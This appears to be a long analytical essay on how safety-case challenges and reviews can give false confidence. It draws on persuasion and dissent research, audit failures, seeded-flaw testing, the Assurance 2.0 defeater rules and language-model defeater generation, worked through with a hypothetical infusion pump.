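Tormala and Petty studied how certain people are of an opinion after resisting an attack on it themselves. They had participants argue against a message that contradicted their opinion. In one experiment, published in 2002, they told some participants that the message contained compelling reasons and others that its reasons were weak. Opinions afterwards were similar in both groups, but those who thought they had resisted compelling reasons were more certain of theirs. Across the experiments, resisting an attack made people more certain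 only when they believed the attack was strong; otherwise their certainty did not change.

This makes sense if people treat their own resistance as evidence. Someone who has answered a strong argument infers that their opinion can withstand one, but learns little from answering a weak one. Mayo's idea of a severe test rests on similar reasoning. In everyday reasoning, though, people rely on how strong they believe the argument was, and they can be wrong about that.

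*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) shows how easily people can be misled. In its first experiment, 241 American students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read three arguments against such tests. Half had been told to expect the strongest arguments and half the weakest, but all of them read the same text. The students wrote down their thoughts and then received a fake computer analysis, which gave everyone 9 out of 10. It told some students that they had refuted the message very well and others that they had supported their own opinion very well. A second experiment used the same procedure with 287 students and a proposal for compulsory work at their university.

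The table gives the students' average certainty on a scale from 1 to 9.

| What the computer told the students | Message labelled weak | Message labelled strong |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: you refuted the message | 6.12 | 7.00 |
| First experiment: you supported your opinion | 6.66 | 6.53 |
| Second experiment: you refuted the message | 6.38 | 6.93 |
| Second experiment: you supported your opinion | 6.62 | 6.58 |

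In the first experiment, the label alone made a difference of almost 0.9 points in certainty among students who believed they had refuted the message, but almost none among those who believed they had supported their own opinion. In both experiments, the least certain students were those who had supposedly refuted a weak message. Neither experiment measured certainty in students whose opinion had not been attacked, so the results show that the two labels had different effects, but not whether certainty rose or fell.

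The second experiment is weaker evidence than its published statistics suggest. The paper reports the difference between 6.38 and 6.93 as 0.53 standard deviations, but the averages and standard deviations it gives imply about 0.34. With those figures, the difference is only borderline significant. The first experiment deserves more weight because its figures are consistent with each other.

In two later experiments, Tormala and Petty varied the expertise of the message's source. People who argued against the message became more certain of their own opinion only when the source had high expertise and they thought carefully about the message. In four further experiments in the same line of research, people who believed they had argued badly became less certain of their opinion, even though they had kept it, and a second attack then persuaded them more easily.

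That last result suggests that a poor answer can make readers less confident when they recognize that it is poor. Committee members might have become less sure of the pump if they had read the whole exchange over number 14 instead of a table of closed findings.

In all these experiments the participants argued for themselves, whereas the committee learned that an author had answered somebody else. Kellogg Insight's *What's in a Message Frame?* describes five experiments that come closer to the committee's situation. Derek Rucker and his coauthors gave people the same information about a product but presented it as the result of weighing either both sides or only one. The article reports that framing can make consumers more certain. A committee might react in the same way to a cover note saying that independent reviewers have considered the arguments for and against the pump, even though the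 note would add no facts about the alarm.

The last step in the worry is that certainty makes people harder to persuade. Psychologists generally accept this, but *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) disputes that it always happens. It proposes, based on three experiments, that certainty instead amplifies whatever effect an opinion already has. On that view, a committee member who became certain that the case for the pump was mixed need not become harder to persuade. The worry applies best to people who already favour approval and have few reservations.

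### The objection that passes for a serious one

Together, the experiments on certainty suggest that a token objection is most misleading when a prestigious panel raises it and readers mistake it for a serious objection. This is an inference, because no single experiment described here combined an expert panel, an easy objection and a reader who mistook it for a hard one.

Suppose the pump's maker pays three well-known professors of medical engineering to review the safety case in one afternoon. They ask whether the alarm is loud enough, whether the engineers calibrated the motor test and whether the hazard analysis followed the standard. The maker answers each question with a thick report. The questions are all relevant, but any competent maker could answer them. The committee sees famous names, technical questions and full replies, and certainty should rise most under these conditions.

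Suppose a junior engineer objects to a typing error and a slow stopwatch, and the maker deals with both. A committee that reads the exchange will probably feel no surer than before. Padding a log with trivia may therefore do little to convince anyone who reads the entries. It could still convince someone who reads only the total, because they can't tell from "31 findings, all closed" whether the findings were hard to answer. None of these experiments varied the number of objections, so this is a guess.

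Some of the extra confidence in an expert panel is reasonable, because experts are more likely to find a serious flaw if they have the time and access to look for one. But readers may trust a panel because of its reputation even when it has examined a case as little as QinetiQ examined the Nimrod safety case.

The same evidence gives an author who wants easy approval a reason to prefer moderately difficult objections from distinguished people. An author who invites eminent reviewers, gives them little time and answers whatever they ask will get much the same result without planning it.

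### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Organisations that worry about agreeing too easily sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever that person really thinks. Inoculation research suggests that if the advocate's arguments are weaker than a real opponent's and the group refutes them, a real opponent may then find the group harder to persuade.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who object because they actually disagree. In an early study, authentic dissent led people to think again, while a devil's advocate mainly prompted thoughts that supported the group's initial view, possibly because participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed.

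Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared three forms of devil's advocate with authentic dissent, in which someone argues a position without being given the role. In one form, participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position; in another, they knew that the advocate disagreed with it; and in the third, they did not know. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. Authentic dissent did better than all three forms, even the one in which the advocate was known to believe the argument.

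The finding ranks assigned dissent below sincere dissent, so it does not show that a devil's advocate is worse than having no dissenter. Producing good solutions is also a different task from deciding whether a safety claim is true.

Not every appointed reviewer is a devil's advocate. The pump's maker assigned the challenger to look for faults but did not tell her what to conclude. She wrote number 14 because she doubted that a nurse would hear the alarm, so her dissent was authentic even though it was her job. A reviewer is more like a devil's advocate when a manager tells them to "argue the other side for ten minutes", or when they have to supply a fixed number of objections and make up the last few. Committee members may still discount a sincere objection if they think reviewers always have to say something, but these studies do not test that.

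Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found more benefit from assigned dissent in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*. They studied the tendency to continue with a losing course of action or even put more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three, some whose members had the same preference and some whose members differed. In some groups one member played devil's advocate, while other groups discussed the choice without that structure. Over several decisions, groups that had both differing preferences and a devil's advocate escalated less.

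This result is compatible with Nemeth's. A devil's advocate may be poor at creating disagreement but useful for getting existing disagreement discussed. Members who already have doubts may speak more freely when someone else has the job of objecting, or the procedure may make the group spend longer on the case against. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Greitemeyer and colleagues also question how rational the behaviour was, because putting less money into a struggling option is not always better.

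The result suggests that a devices committee should ask each member for a private view of the safety case before the meeting. If the views differ, a devil's advocate may help the doubters be heard. If everyone already favours approval, appointing one of them to object is more likely to produce token objections, and the committee would do better to find someone with real doubts.

### From students to safety engineers

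Most of these experiments concern opinions that have little in common with a safety claim. None of them gave a safety case to an engineer or an approver. McGuire, Fransen and colleagues, and the 2023 experiments on labels all used students. Several differences affect whether the results transfer to safety cases, and some make it more likely while others make it less likely.

McGuire warned against applying his findings to beliefs that are not truisms. When people know that a belief is controversial, they already have a motive to look for arguments for it, so refuting objections adds less. They might even avoid refutations because these remind them of the objections. The approvers of a new kind of medical pump probably expect doubts, so inoculation may have only a weak effect on them.

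Other safety claims are much closer to truisms, such as the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". McGuire studied people who had never heard a serious attack on their belief. If his results apply to any safety claims, they should apply to claims about old systems with good records, where ritual challenge is also most tempting.

Expertise should help, since an engineer is more likely than a student to notice that a reply about loudness misses the point. But experts can also think of more arguments for what they already believe, and McGuire thought that people become resistant to new objections by thinking of such arguments. The four experiments on people who believed they had argued badly also give reason to doubt that expertise helps. Those people became less certain and therefore easier to persuade, which will rarely happen to an expert who rarely feels that they have lost an argument.

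High stakes may not protect approvers from unearned confidence. An approver may have to answer for deaths, while the Dutch students received €7.50 or course credit, so approvers will probably think harder. In Tormala and Petty's work, resisting an attack raised certainty mainly among people who were thinking hard, so a conscientious committee that works through impressive but easy objections could end up surer than one that skims them. It would also be more likely to notice that the objections were easy, and no experiment here shows which effect would be larger.

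The laboratory attacks were also unlike those an approver meets. McGuire's students had to read an anonymous, authoritative text. He thought it risky to generalise to attacks that people could avoid, or that came from friends or an authority who was present. An approver meets attacks of these kinds, such as a night nurse's letter that is easy to put aside or a chief engineer's objection in the meeting, which is harder to ignore.

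Finally, the experiments measured ratings on a scale, whereas approvers make decisions. A student whose belief falls from 13 to 11 still agrees with a slogan about education. The same fall might lead an approver to stop using the pump, or it might change nothing. The second experiment on labels came a little closer to measuring action by asking students how willing they were to defend their opinion in public or sign a petition, though saying they would sign a petition is still different from signing an approval. Among those who thought they had refuted the message, willingness was 6.61 out of 9 when the label was "strong" and 5.78 when it was "weak".

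Accident reports cannot show whether answering weak objections makes people more confident. Shuttle managers who relied on earlier reviews of foam strikes behaved as if closed findings had made them resistant to new doubts, but they also had a schedule to keep and a record of safe landings, either of which could explain the same behaviour.

A direct test would give real engineers a safety case with a known gap, such as the pump's. One group would read only the case, a second would also read a log of token objections with good answers, and a third would read the case and a log of serious objections with good answers. A few days later, all three groups would receive the night nurse's letter and say whether they would suspend the pump. The second group matters most, because nothing in its log is a good reason to dismiss her letter.

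The main difficulty is finding enough engineers. If the effect were as large as the one Fransen and colleagues found between refutation and no treatment, the study would need a little over 90 people in each group, or about 280 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect half that size would require nearly four times as many. By comparison, Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners.

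## How can a ritual challenge be recognised before an accident?

Rae and Alexander say that the mechanisms they describe are visible only in hindsight. For organisations that have had no accident, they suggest asking how often safety work leads to significant changes in design or operations.

A low rate of change is ambiguous, because a challenge to a sound safety case also changes little. Suppose that 90% of ritual challenges leave the argument almost untouched, and that 60% of honest ones do too, because most of the cases they examine are sound. If a review was initially judged equally likely to be ritual or honest, learning that it changed almost nothing should raise the probability that it was ritual only from 50% to 60%. These percentages are invented, but with any plausible figures a low rate of change is a reason to examine a review more closely, not proof that it was worthless.

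### Six signs and their innocent explanations

Suppose the maker revises the infusion pump two years after the first approval, and four reviewers challenge the new safety case. Their log contains 120 comments, all closed.

Only 20 of the 120 comments are substantive, meaning that they would weaken a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence if they were right. The other 100 concern spelling, layout and wording. The reviewers may have lacked the time or knowledge for anything harder, but close readers also notice spelling mistakes, and logging them lowers the substantive share however good the other comments are. An author who challenged the argument while writing it, as Hawkins recommends, also leaves fewer serious faults to find. It is more informative to see which parts of the argument the 20 comments address. If none concerns the step from the alarm to the nurse, the reviewers have probably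 not examined the part that most needs it.

Three comments, 2.5% of the total and 15% of the substantive ones, led the author to change the argument or the pump. Some of the other objections may have been wrong, and the author would have been right to reject those, so the low percentages may not be as bad as they look. An engineer who took no part in writing or reviewing the case should therefore judge which comments were valid. The same engineer should compare the old and new versions of the safety case, because a log entry that reads "text updated" may refer only to a new assumption about the nurse's hearing.

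The author closed 14 of the 20 substantive findings. The author may have decided alone which answers were good enough, or the challengers may have agreed by telephone and left the author to update the log, which is common sense in a small firm. The challengers can settle this fairly quickly by saying, for each finding, whether they saw the reply, whether they accepted it and what persuaded them.

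Twelve of the closures came in the two days before the devices committee met. This could be a rush to clear the log, but people also work to deadlines, coordinators update logs in batches, and one late test report can resolve several findings. The dates of the evidence help to separate these explanations. If a ward study finished that week, the bunching has an obvious cause. If the replies cite only documents that already existed when the challengers wrote their comments, it is hard to see why the answers became acceptable just before the meeting.

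Comment 57, which asks whether a nurse can hear the alarm through a closed door, repeats number 14 from the first review. Findings often return because the earlier answer did not deal with them, as happened with the shuttle's foam. But the new reviewer may not know the history, or the hospital may have moved its patients into single rooms, so that an old question needs a new answer. Comparing the two replies shows which explanation applies. If the second contains no evidence that the first lacked, nobody has investigated the doubt in two years. A returning finding is a good sign about the challengers, who have spotted the same gap twice. The weakness is in how their findings are handled afterwards. Each review restarts its numbering, so someone has to search the old logs by subject to notice the repetition.

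The last sign comes from the approvers' confidence. Each committee member privately writes down how confident they are in the pump before seeing the review's results, and again afterwards. The first rating can't be filled in later, because people's later accounts of what they believed are unreliable. Rae and Alexander point out that witnesses to an accident reconcile their old beliefs with what they have since learned, so a witness who says "I should have known" is mainly showing how they think now.

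Suppose the committee's average confidence rises from 80% to 95%. Part of the rise may be justified, since the author made three repairs and the members may also have read new test results. After a clean review, though, the earlier model would justify the same rise only if d·b were about 0.79, where d is the chance of raising a serious flaw and b is the chance that a correct finding has an effect. The committee can then ask whether it believes that the reviewers and the maker together catch and act on about four in five serious flaws. If nobody has evidence for that, the members are giving the review too much credit.

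Most of these signs depend on what people wrote down. In Australia's home insulation program, an industry representative recalled that when he raised safety concerns at a consultation meeting, the official chairing it noted them and moved on. Rae and Alexander quote the inquiry's observation that the minutes did not match his recollection. The official may only have been trying to keep order in a divided industry, but a later reader of the minutes would not know that anyone had objected. Challengers should therefore also say which concerns they thought of raising but decided not to, because no log covers these.

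### Audits that miss the danger

Auditors usually examine an organisation's safety arrangements as a whole, whereas a challenger examines one argument, but both can reassure people without finding much. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, went through 44 major accident reports and collected statements about what audits could have done but did not do. They found nine kinds of failure, which they sorted into four groups:

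- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- They did not deal adequately with known problems that were getting worse.
- The people involved were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, or missed threats while praising the organisation's performance.

Hutchinson and his coauthors use "failing silently" to describe auditors missing a threat while praising performance. Some of the other failures could show up in the pump's log. A known problem that gets worse tends to reappear as a repeat finding, and confusion about scope shows up when the reviewers and the committee give different accounts of what the review was for. A silent failure leaves no such sign, because the report reads like one from a competent audit of a safe site.

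The study shows which failures investigators repeatedly describe, but it cannot show how often audits fail in these ways, because all 44 reports followed an accident. An auditor who found and fixed a danger in time would not appear in such a report. The investigators also knew what the auditors should have been looking for. The study still gives a reason not to rely on a review's paperwork alone. Catching a silent failure requires giving the reviewers a task whose answer is already known.

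### Planting flaws to see who finds them

A seeded flaw is an error that someone plants on purpose to measure how often reviewers find such errors. A seeding test for the pump could run as follows:

1. An engineer outside the review team writes 12 flaws and seals the list. She bases them on flaws that got past earlier reviews or contributed to accidents.
2. She inserts them into a copy of the safety case that nobody will use for the approval.
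3. The reviewers work on that copy. They know that the organisation sometimes plants flaws, but not when.
4. Before they start, she records what counts as finding each flaw. "The alarm section needs work" would not count as noticing that a condition is missing.
5. Afterwards she reveals the list, checks that no seeded flaw has reached the real safety case, and passes on everything else that the reviewers found.

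The 12 should include all three kinds of defeater. To undermine the evidence, she could swap a test report for one from an earlier version of the pump's software. She could leave an inference open to an undercutting defeater by deleting the condition that the battery must be charged for the alarm to sound. To rebut the top claim, she could add an appendix describing an overdose in a trial and leave the overdose out of the main text.

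Medical journals have run tests of this kind on their reviewers, with poor results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). Some reviewers were trained, either face to face or with a self-taught package, but this improved their detection of errors only slightly. If safety reviewers are similar, a short course will not raise d much.

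*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. A safety case challenger makes the same kind of mistake by accepting that the alarm is loud enough without asking whether a nurse will come.

Counting the planted errors that reviewers report can make them look worse than they are. In an earlier *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, reviewers mentioned about two on average, and the journal's former editor Richard Smith said that none spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, one of those reviewers, gives another explanation for the low counts in the letters by Greenhalgh and Wells to *Times Higher Education*. She had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to supply more, but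 the editors never asked. She would have scored at most three out of eight, although her review was enough to stop the paper.

The figures from Schroter and colleagues allow a partial check on this objection. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that patients had been assigned to treatments in a biased way, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. So the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had missed more, and they cannot all have been saving time after finding a fatal flaw. A seeding test for safety cases should record how many flaws the reviewers raised and whether those flaws would have stopped the approval.

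Safety reviewers may do better than journal reviewers, who typically work alone and cannot question the author. A team of four reviewing a pump also has four chances to notice each flaw. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others, the team would find 76% of them. But some flaws are much easier to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each flaw in one half of the set and no chance of finding the rest. The average reviewer still finds 30%, but the team finds only 49%. The test therefore has to measure what the team finds, and the results for each kind of flaw are more useful than the total.

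The test also cannot include flaws that nobody has imagined. The engineer could plant a missing condition about the pump's battery, but before the Deepwater Horizon accident very few people would have thought to plant one about buckled drill pipe. A seeded flaw can also be too easy to find if it is clumsily inserted and contradicts the surrounding text. In either case, the measured d will be higher than the reviewers' chance of finding the flaws that matter most.

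### Estimating d and b from the pump's log

The fresh reader judges ten of the 20 substantive comments on the revised pump to be valid. Three of those ten led to a change, so b is about 3/10, or 0.3. The reviewers' copy contained 12 seeded flaws, and they found five, so d is about 5/12, or 0.42. Comments about seeded flaws are not among the 120. The product d·b is 0.125.

These estimates are most useful for the next review. Suppose the maker updates the pump again, the same team reviews the case in the same way, and the case comes through clean. A committee that was 80% confident beforehand should then be 82% confident. Even if the maker acted on every correct finding, the reviewers' d of 0.42 would justify only 87% confidence.

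For this pump, the committee has seven valid comments that changed nothing, which are better evidence than an estimate. It can ask the maker about each one.

The seeding result also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws the reviewers missed. They found five of the 12 seeded flaws. If they found real flaws at the same rate, the ten valid comments correspond to about 24 real flaws, of which about 14 are still undiscovered. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as seeded ones and that the fresh reader's judgement is correct.

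Samples this small leave much uncertainty. The table uses exact 95% confidence intervals for the two proportions. One outer column combines the two lower limits, and the other combines the two upper limits.

| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, from 5 of 12 seeded flaws | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| b, from 3 of 10 valid comments | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| d·b | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| Confidence after a clean result, starting from 80% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 88.3% |

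Both figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the realistic range is somewhat narrower. The number of undiscovered flaws is even less certain. It would be about four if d were 0.72 and about 56 if d were 0.15.

The estimate is still useful because even the highest figure in the table is well below the 97.6% that a committee would reach by assuming a d·b of 0.9. But to know b to within about ten percentage points, the maker would need around 80 valid findings, and to know d as precisely, it would need more than 90 seeded flaws. No single review will provide that many, though a company could collect them over several years if its reviewers and its way of handling findings stayed much the same.

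The estimate of b depends on who judges the comments as well as on sampling error. Another fresh reader might judge only six of the comments valid, including the three that led to changes, which would raise b to 0.5. Two readers should therefore judge the comments separately and report where they disagree. The three changes may also have been the easiest to make. If the seven neglected comments would each have delayed the pump by months, b is lower than 0.3 for the kind of comment that could stop an unsafe pump.

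### Do language models find more flaws or more objections?

A language model can produce a long list of defeaters in minutes. This could raise d or fill the log with token objections.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. Three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters. About 52% were concrete about what the doubt was, where in the argument it applied and why it mattered. About 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent. In Viger's examples, a useful defeater is that a car's cruise control may not cope with wrong sensor inputs, and a useless one is that there might be some factor nobody has considered.

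Eight practitioners then used the method while developing assurance cases, and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. Roughly 30% of the defeaters in this study came only from the model and 23% only from the practitioners. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first attempt.

This is fair evidence that a model adds relevant doubts, but much weaker evidence that d goes up, because d concerns serious flaws and a practitioner may add a defeater just because it is reasonable and easy to answer. The sample was small, and the group evaluated its own method. Several of Viger's collaborators also work for Critical Systems Labs, which has since built the technique into a product.

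Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly safe in this role, since an invented defeater creates false doubt and at worst makes engineers too cautious. That is true of an engineer who takes every doubt seriously, but once the safety case's author has refuted an invented defeater, it adds to the committee's total of closed findings. The list also takes time to read. At ten minutes each, 171 defeaters would take 28.5 hours, and if practitioners kept only 32% of them, more than 19 of those hours would be spent on the ones they rejected.

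Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the Assurance 2.0 approach to safety cases, gave ChatGPT and Gemini Pro the same project report and asked both for defeaters (*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, 2025). Both lists covered the core risks, such as unsound tools and missing requirements, but each had items the other lacked. Neither included the defeater he considered key, although they did find its general class. He concludes that the models can act as a second opinion, but that long, persuasive lists may obscure the key issues, reduce scrutiny and replace an engineer's own thinking.

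Reviewers often name a class of flaw without identifying a specific instance. An author can answer "human factors may affect the alarm response" with a paragraph about training, but "a nurse at the far end of the ward cannot hear this alarm through a closed door" is much harder to answer in general terms. A list of classes is useful if an engineer uses it to look for specific flaws, but nearly useless if the author answers each class in general terms.

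Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They tag and release one catch, then see how many tagged fish turn up in a second. Similarly, if two lists contain n₁ and n₂ items and share m, the estimated total is n₁·n₂/m. Bloomfield's full lists gave a total of about 70, and the 20 most important defeaters gave about 30. He calls the exercise speculative and says the numbers are not meaningful.

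There are two reasons to agree with him. First, the models learned from much of the same material, so they will tend to find and miss the same things, which makes m too large and the estimated total too small. Second, a lake holds a definite number of fish, but the number of defeaters depends on how finely someone divides the doubts. Graydon made the same objection to the Baconian score. The method would make more sense for two human teams looking for errors of fact, which are easier to count.

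An automated check can pass an error. In a related experiment, Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and then back into English. The meaning changed or disappeared in 36 of them, about 13%. Comparing the original with the retranslated sentence exposed many losses, but it can miss an error in the first translation. If the source only mentions a threat assessment and the model wrongly records that the assessment "is adequate", the retranslation repeats "is adequate". Someone who checks only whether the logical form and the retranslation match will approve a claim that is not in the source.

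Both sets of results date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones may well find particular flaws that those models could describe only vaguely. To check, two comparable teams could review the same safety case, with the same seeded flaws and the same number of hours, but only one team would have a model. If that team raises more of the serious flaws, d has gone up. If it only logs more comments, the model has added to the work of closing comments without raising d.

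### When the measures become targets

Each measure is informative only while people have no reason to manipulate it. Once a manager's bonus or a project's approval depends on the figure, people can easily raise their score without improving the challenge itself.

| Measure | How to improve the figure alone |
|---|---|
| Share of substantive comments | Stop logging spelling mistakes, or label minor comments "substantive" |
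| Share of findings that led to a change | Leave easy faults in the draft for reviewers to find, then fix them |
| Who closed the findings | Ask a colleague to press "close" on the author's behalf |
| Closures before a deadline | Send the same weak replies three weeks earlier |
| Findings that return | Merge old findings into one vague entry, or choose reviewers who won't repeat them |
| Approvers' rise in confidence | Write down a cautious second figure and vote as before |
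| Seeded flaws found | Plant obvious flaws, or hint at where they are |
| Number of defeaters considered | Have a language model write them and draft the answers |

Planting faults for reviewers to find is probably the most harmful of these, because it makes b look high on findings that can be accepted without consequence. If reviewers have a target for finding planted faults, they may also start looking for sentences that seem inserted and stop asking whether a nurse would come.

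Using several measures together makes gaming harder, but a determined author can still game them all. A surprise check of a few findings is harder to prepare for. In the pump's log, seven of the 20 substantive findings were valid but changed nothing. A fresh reader who spends perhaps a day reading the full exchange on five of the 20, drawn at random, has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of those seven. The committee should appoint the reader and draw the sample itself, because a maker that chose the findings could offer the three that led to changes.

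## What makes a challenge finding binding?

A finding is binding if it blocks or changes a decision until someone other than the author accepts the answer to it. Comment 14, about whether a nurse hears the infusion pump's alarm, was not binding. The challenger accepted an answer, but nothing in the maker's process would have stopped the devices committee from approving the pump if she had rejected it.

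Four questions help to tell whether an arrangement makes findings binding:

- Who may close a finding?
- What happens to the decision while the finding is open?
- Who sees the answer itself, and not just the word "closed"?
- Could people satisfy the rule without learning or changing anything?

The last question matters even where the rules require an answer. After the foam strike on shuttle mission STS-7, NASA required proof of safety, but reviewers discussed only the repair.

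### A doubt that reaches the top claim

In Assurance 2.0, the approach to safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby advocate, developers and evaluators can attach a defeater to any part of a case. They explain that attaching even a vague one, such as "I think there is something wrong here", stops the argument from counting as valid.

Bloomfield and colleagues set out how the effect spreads. Their rules assess each claim as true, false or unsupported, where "unsupported" means that the argument for the claim is incomplete or contested. Suppose the challenger attaches number 14 to the step from the alarm to the nurse:

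1. The claim that a nurse stops the pump in time becomes unsupported, whatever the bench test showed.
2. A larger claim counts as true only if all the smaller claims beneath it are true. The top claim, that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose, therefore becomes unsupported too.
3. The case stays "open" until someone deals with number 14. The claims about excessive rates and other routes to an overdose keep their support, so the author can see where the work is needed.

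The table shows how the two claims fare as number 14 changes, if the rest of the case is in order.

| State of number 14 | "A nurse stops the pump in time" | Top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has investigated it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| An investigation confirms it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| An investigation refutes it | True | True |
| The author changes the case and marks it "addressed" | True | True |
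| Someone accepts it as a residual risk | True | True |

Under the rules, confirming number 14 removes the top claim's support but doesn't make the claim false. Even if nurses can't hear the alarm, the pump may not overdose anyone, because the motor may never run too fast. Concluding that a claim is false because one argument for it has failed is a fallacy called denying the antecedent.

The first two rows both show as "unsupported" but call for different work. In the first, somebody still has to visit a ward. In the second, somebody has already done so, and the maker has to change the argument or the pump. A committee that sees only the label has to open the defeater to find out which case applies.

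A doubt must be answered in full. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician claims that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. The defeater is that any of the three could be fine now and fail soon. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-life LED, but nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the defeater still stands and the top claim remains unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the case needs a new branch about the future.

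This rule is much stronger than the one in the pump's log, where a single accepted reply changed "open" to "closed". But it applies only to the argument, so a hospital committee can approve a pump whose case is still open unless the hospital's own rules forbid it.

### How a weak rebuttal satisfies the software

The rule ensures that somebody responds to number 14, but not that the response is any good. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, the author's reply about loudness could pass.

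The author attaches a counter-claim to number 14, "a nurse hears the alarm", and selects the option that treats it as the exact opposite of the defeater. The supporting software, called Clarissa/asce, takes the author's word for this, because it does not interpret the wording of claims. Beneath the counter-claim the author puts the report on the alarm's loudness, and records that the report strongly supports it. The rules require the report to be present, and leave its merit to human readers. The counter-claim therefore comes out true, number 14 comes out false, and the top claim regains its support. (A note in the 2024 report says that the software could not yet carry out reasoning of this kind, so the example follows the published rules and not a test of the program.)

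Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a program can check an argument's validity, which concerns its form, but people have to judge its soundness, which concerns what the claims mean. Every step has a written justification, and an evaluator who finds one unconvincing can attach a new defeater to it, which reopens the case.

That safeguard depends on an evaluator who reads the justifications, because the software treats each step as sound unless somebody objects. Its designers rejected a tick-box for each step because a defeater also records the reason for the objection. That is an advantage, but with tick-boxes an unread step would have stayed visibly unticked. In the present design, it looks the same as a step that an expert has studied and approved. If an adviser read as little of a case as QinetiQ did of the Nimrod reports, the case would show no open doubts.

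Even more simply, the author can list as an assumption that the nurse will hear the alarm, as happened in the first review. Under the rules, a statement counts as true once somebody designates it an assumption. The method also requires a justification for the assumption, but "nurses are trained to respond to alarms" would formally satisfy that requirement.

Assurance 2.0 does give evaluators a good question to ask about weak evidence. It is based on a measure by the statistician I. J. Good:

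log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

E is the evidence and C is the claim. The measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The loudness report would be the same whether or not nurses hear the alarm through a closed door, so the ratio is about 1 and its logarithm is about 0. Under the rules, evidence with a measure near zero leaves its claim unsupported, so number 14 would stand if the loudness report were rated honestly.

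The figure for the ward study is very different. Suppose nurses arrive in time for either 99% or 90% of alarms. The probability of 60 timely responses out of 60 is about 55% in the first case and 0.18% in the second, a ratio of about 300. Bloomfield and colleagues allow people to apply the measure without numbers, which is sensible because few engineers could put a figure on the loudness report. But the person who rates the evidence usually also wants the finding closed.

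The numerical side of the method creates a different temptation, which is to raise confidence by deleting part of the argument. The more cautious of Bloomfield and Rushby's two ways to calculate confidence in a top claim adds up the doubts about everything at the bottom of the argument. If the pump's case rests on three smaller claims, each with 5% doubt, the top claim has 15% doubt, or 85% confidence. If the author responds to number 14 by deleting the branch about the alarm, confidence rises to 90%, which would look like an improvement to a reader who checks only the percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this effect and answer that the remaining two claims no longer establish the top one, so the author has to repair the argument before the number means anything.

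### Doubts that stay in the case

Assurance 2.0 uses the term "residual doubts" for doubts that can't be removed at a reasonable cost, or at all. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to survive two faults. Experience indicates that this is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault is always possible.

Once someone has labelled a doubt as residual, the method excludes it when assessing whether the argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it sounds strange to gain confidence that a system has no faults by ignoring doubts that might reveal some. They justify this by requiring people to assess the risk (the likelihood of the failure multiplied by its consequences), set the doubt aside only if that risk is insignificant, and record the judgement in the case.

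They sort these risks into three levels:

- A significant risk is above the threshold for concern by itself. Nobody may treat it as residual, and the developers must remove or reduce it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of the same kind could exceed it together. Ten might be acceptable where 100 would not.
- A negligible risk stays below the threshold even when many doubts of the same kind add up.

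The reason for counting minor risks follows from a bound that Bloomfield and Rushby derive. If a program has checked the form of the argument, a claim C can still be false for three reasons: something is missing from the argument, the evidence misleads, or a step of reasoning is wrong. The probability that C is false is then at most the sum of the doubts of each kind:

P(not C) ≤ P(gaps) + P(evidence) + P(reasoning)

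One hundred separate doubts of 0.1% each could therefore add up to 10%, even if none looks alarming alone. The bound holds only if people have identified all the residual doubts, and it is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that a suspicion that a step of reasoning is wrong, and not just badly explained, can never be accepted without investigation.

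Number 14 can't qualify as a residual doubt until somebody has measured how often nurses miss the alarm, which is what the challenger asked. Suppose 10,000 pumps are in use and each has a motor fault once in 1,000 years on average, which makes ten faults a year. The pumps will deliver a dangerous overdose about once every two years if nurses miss one alarm in 20, but only about once every 20 years if they miss one in 200. The author can't call the risk minor without knowing how often they miss it.

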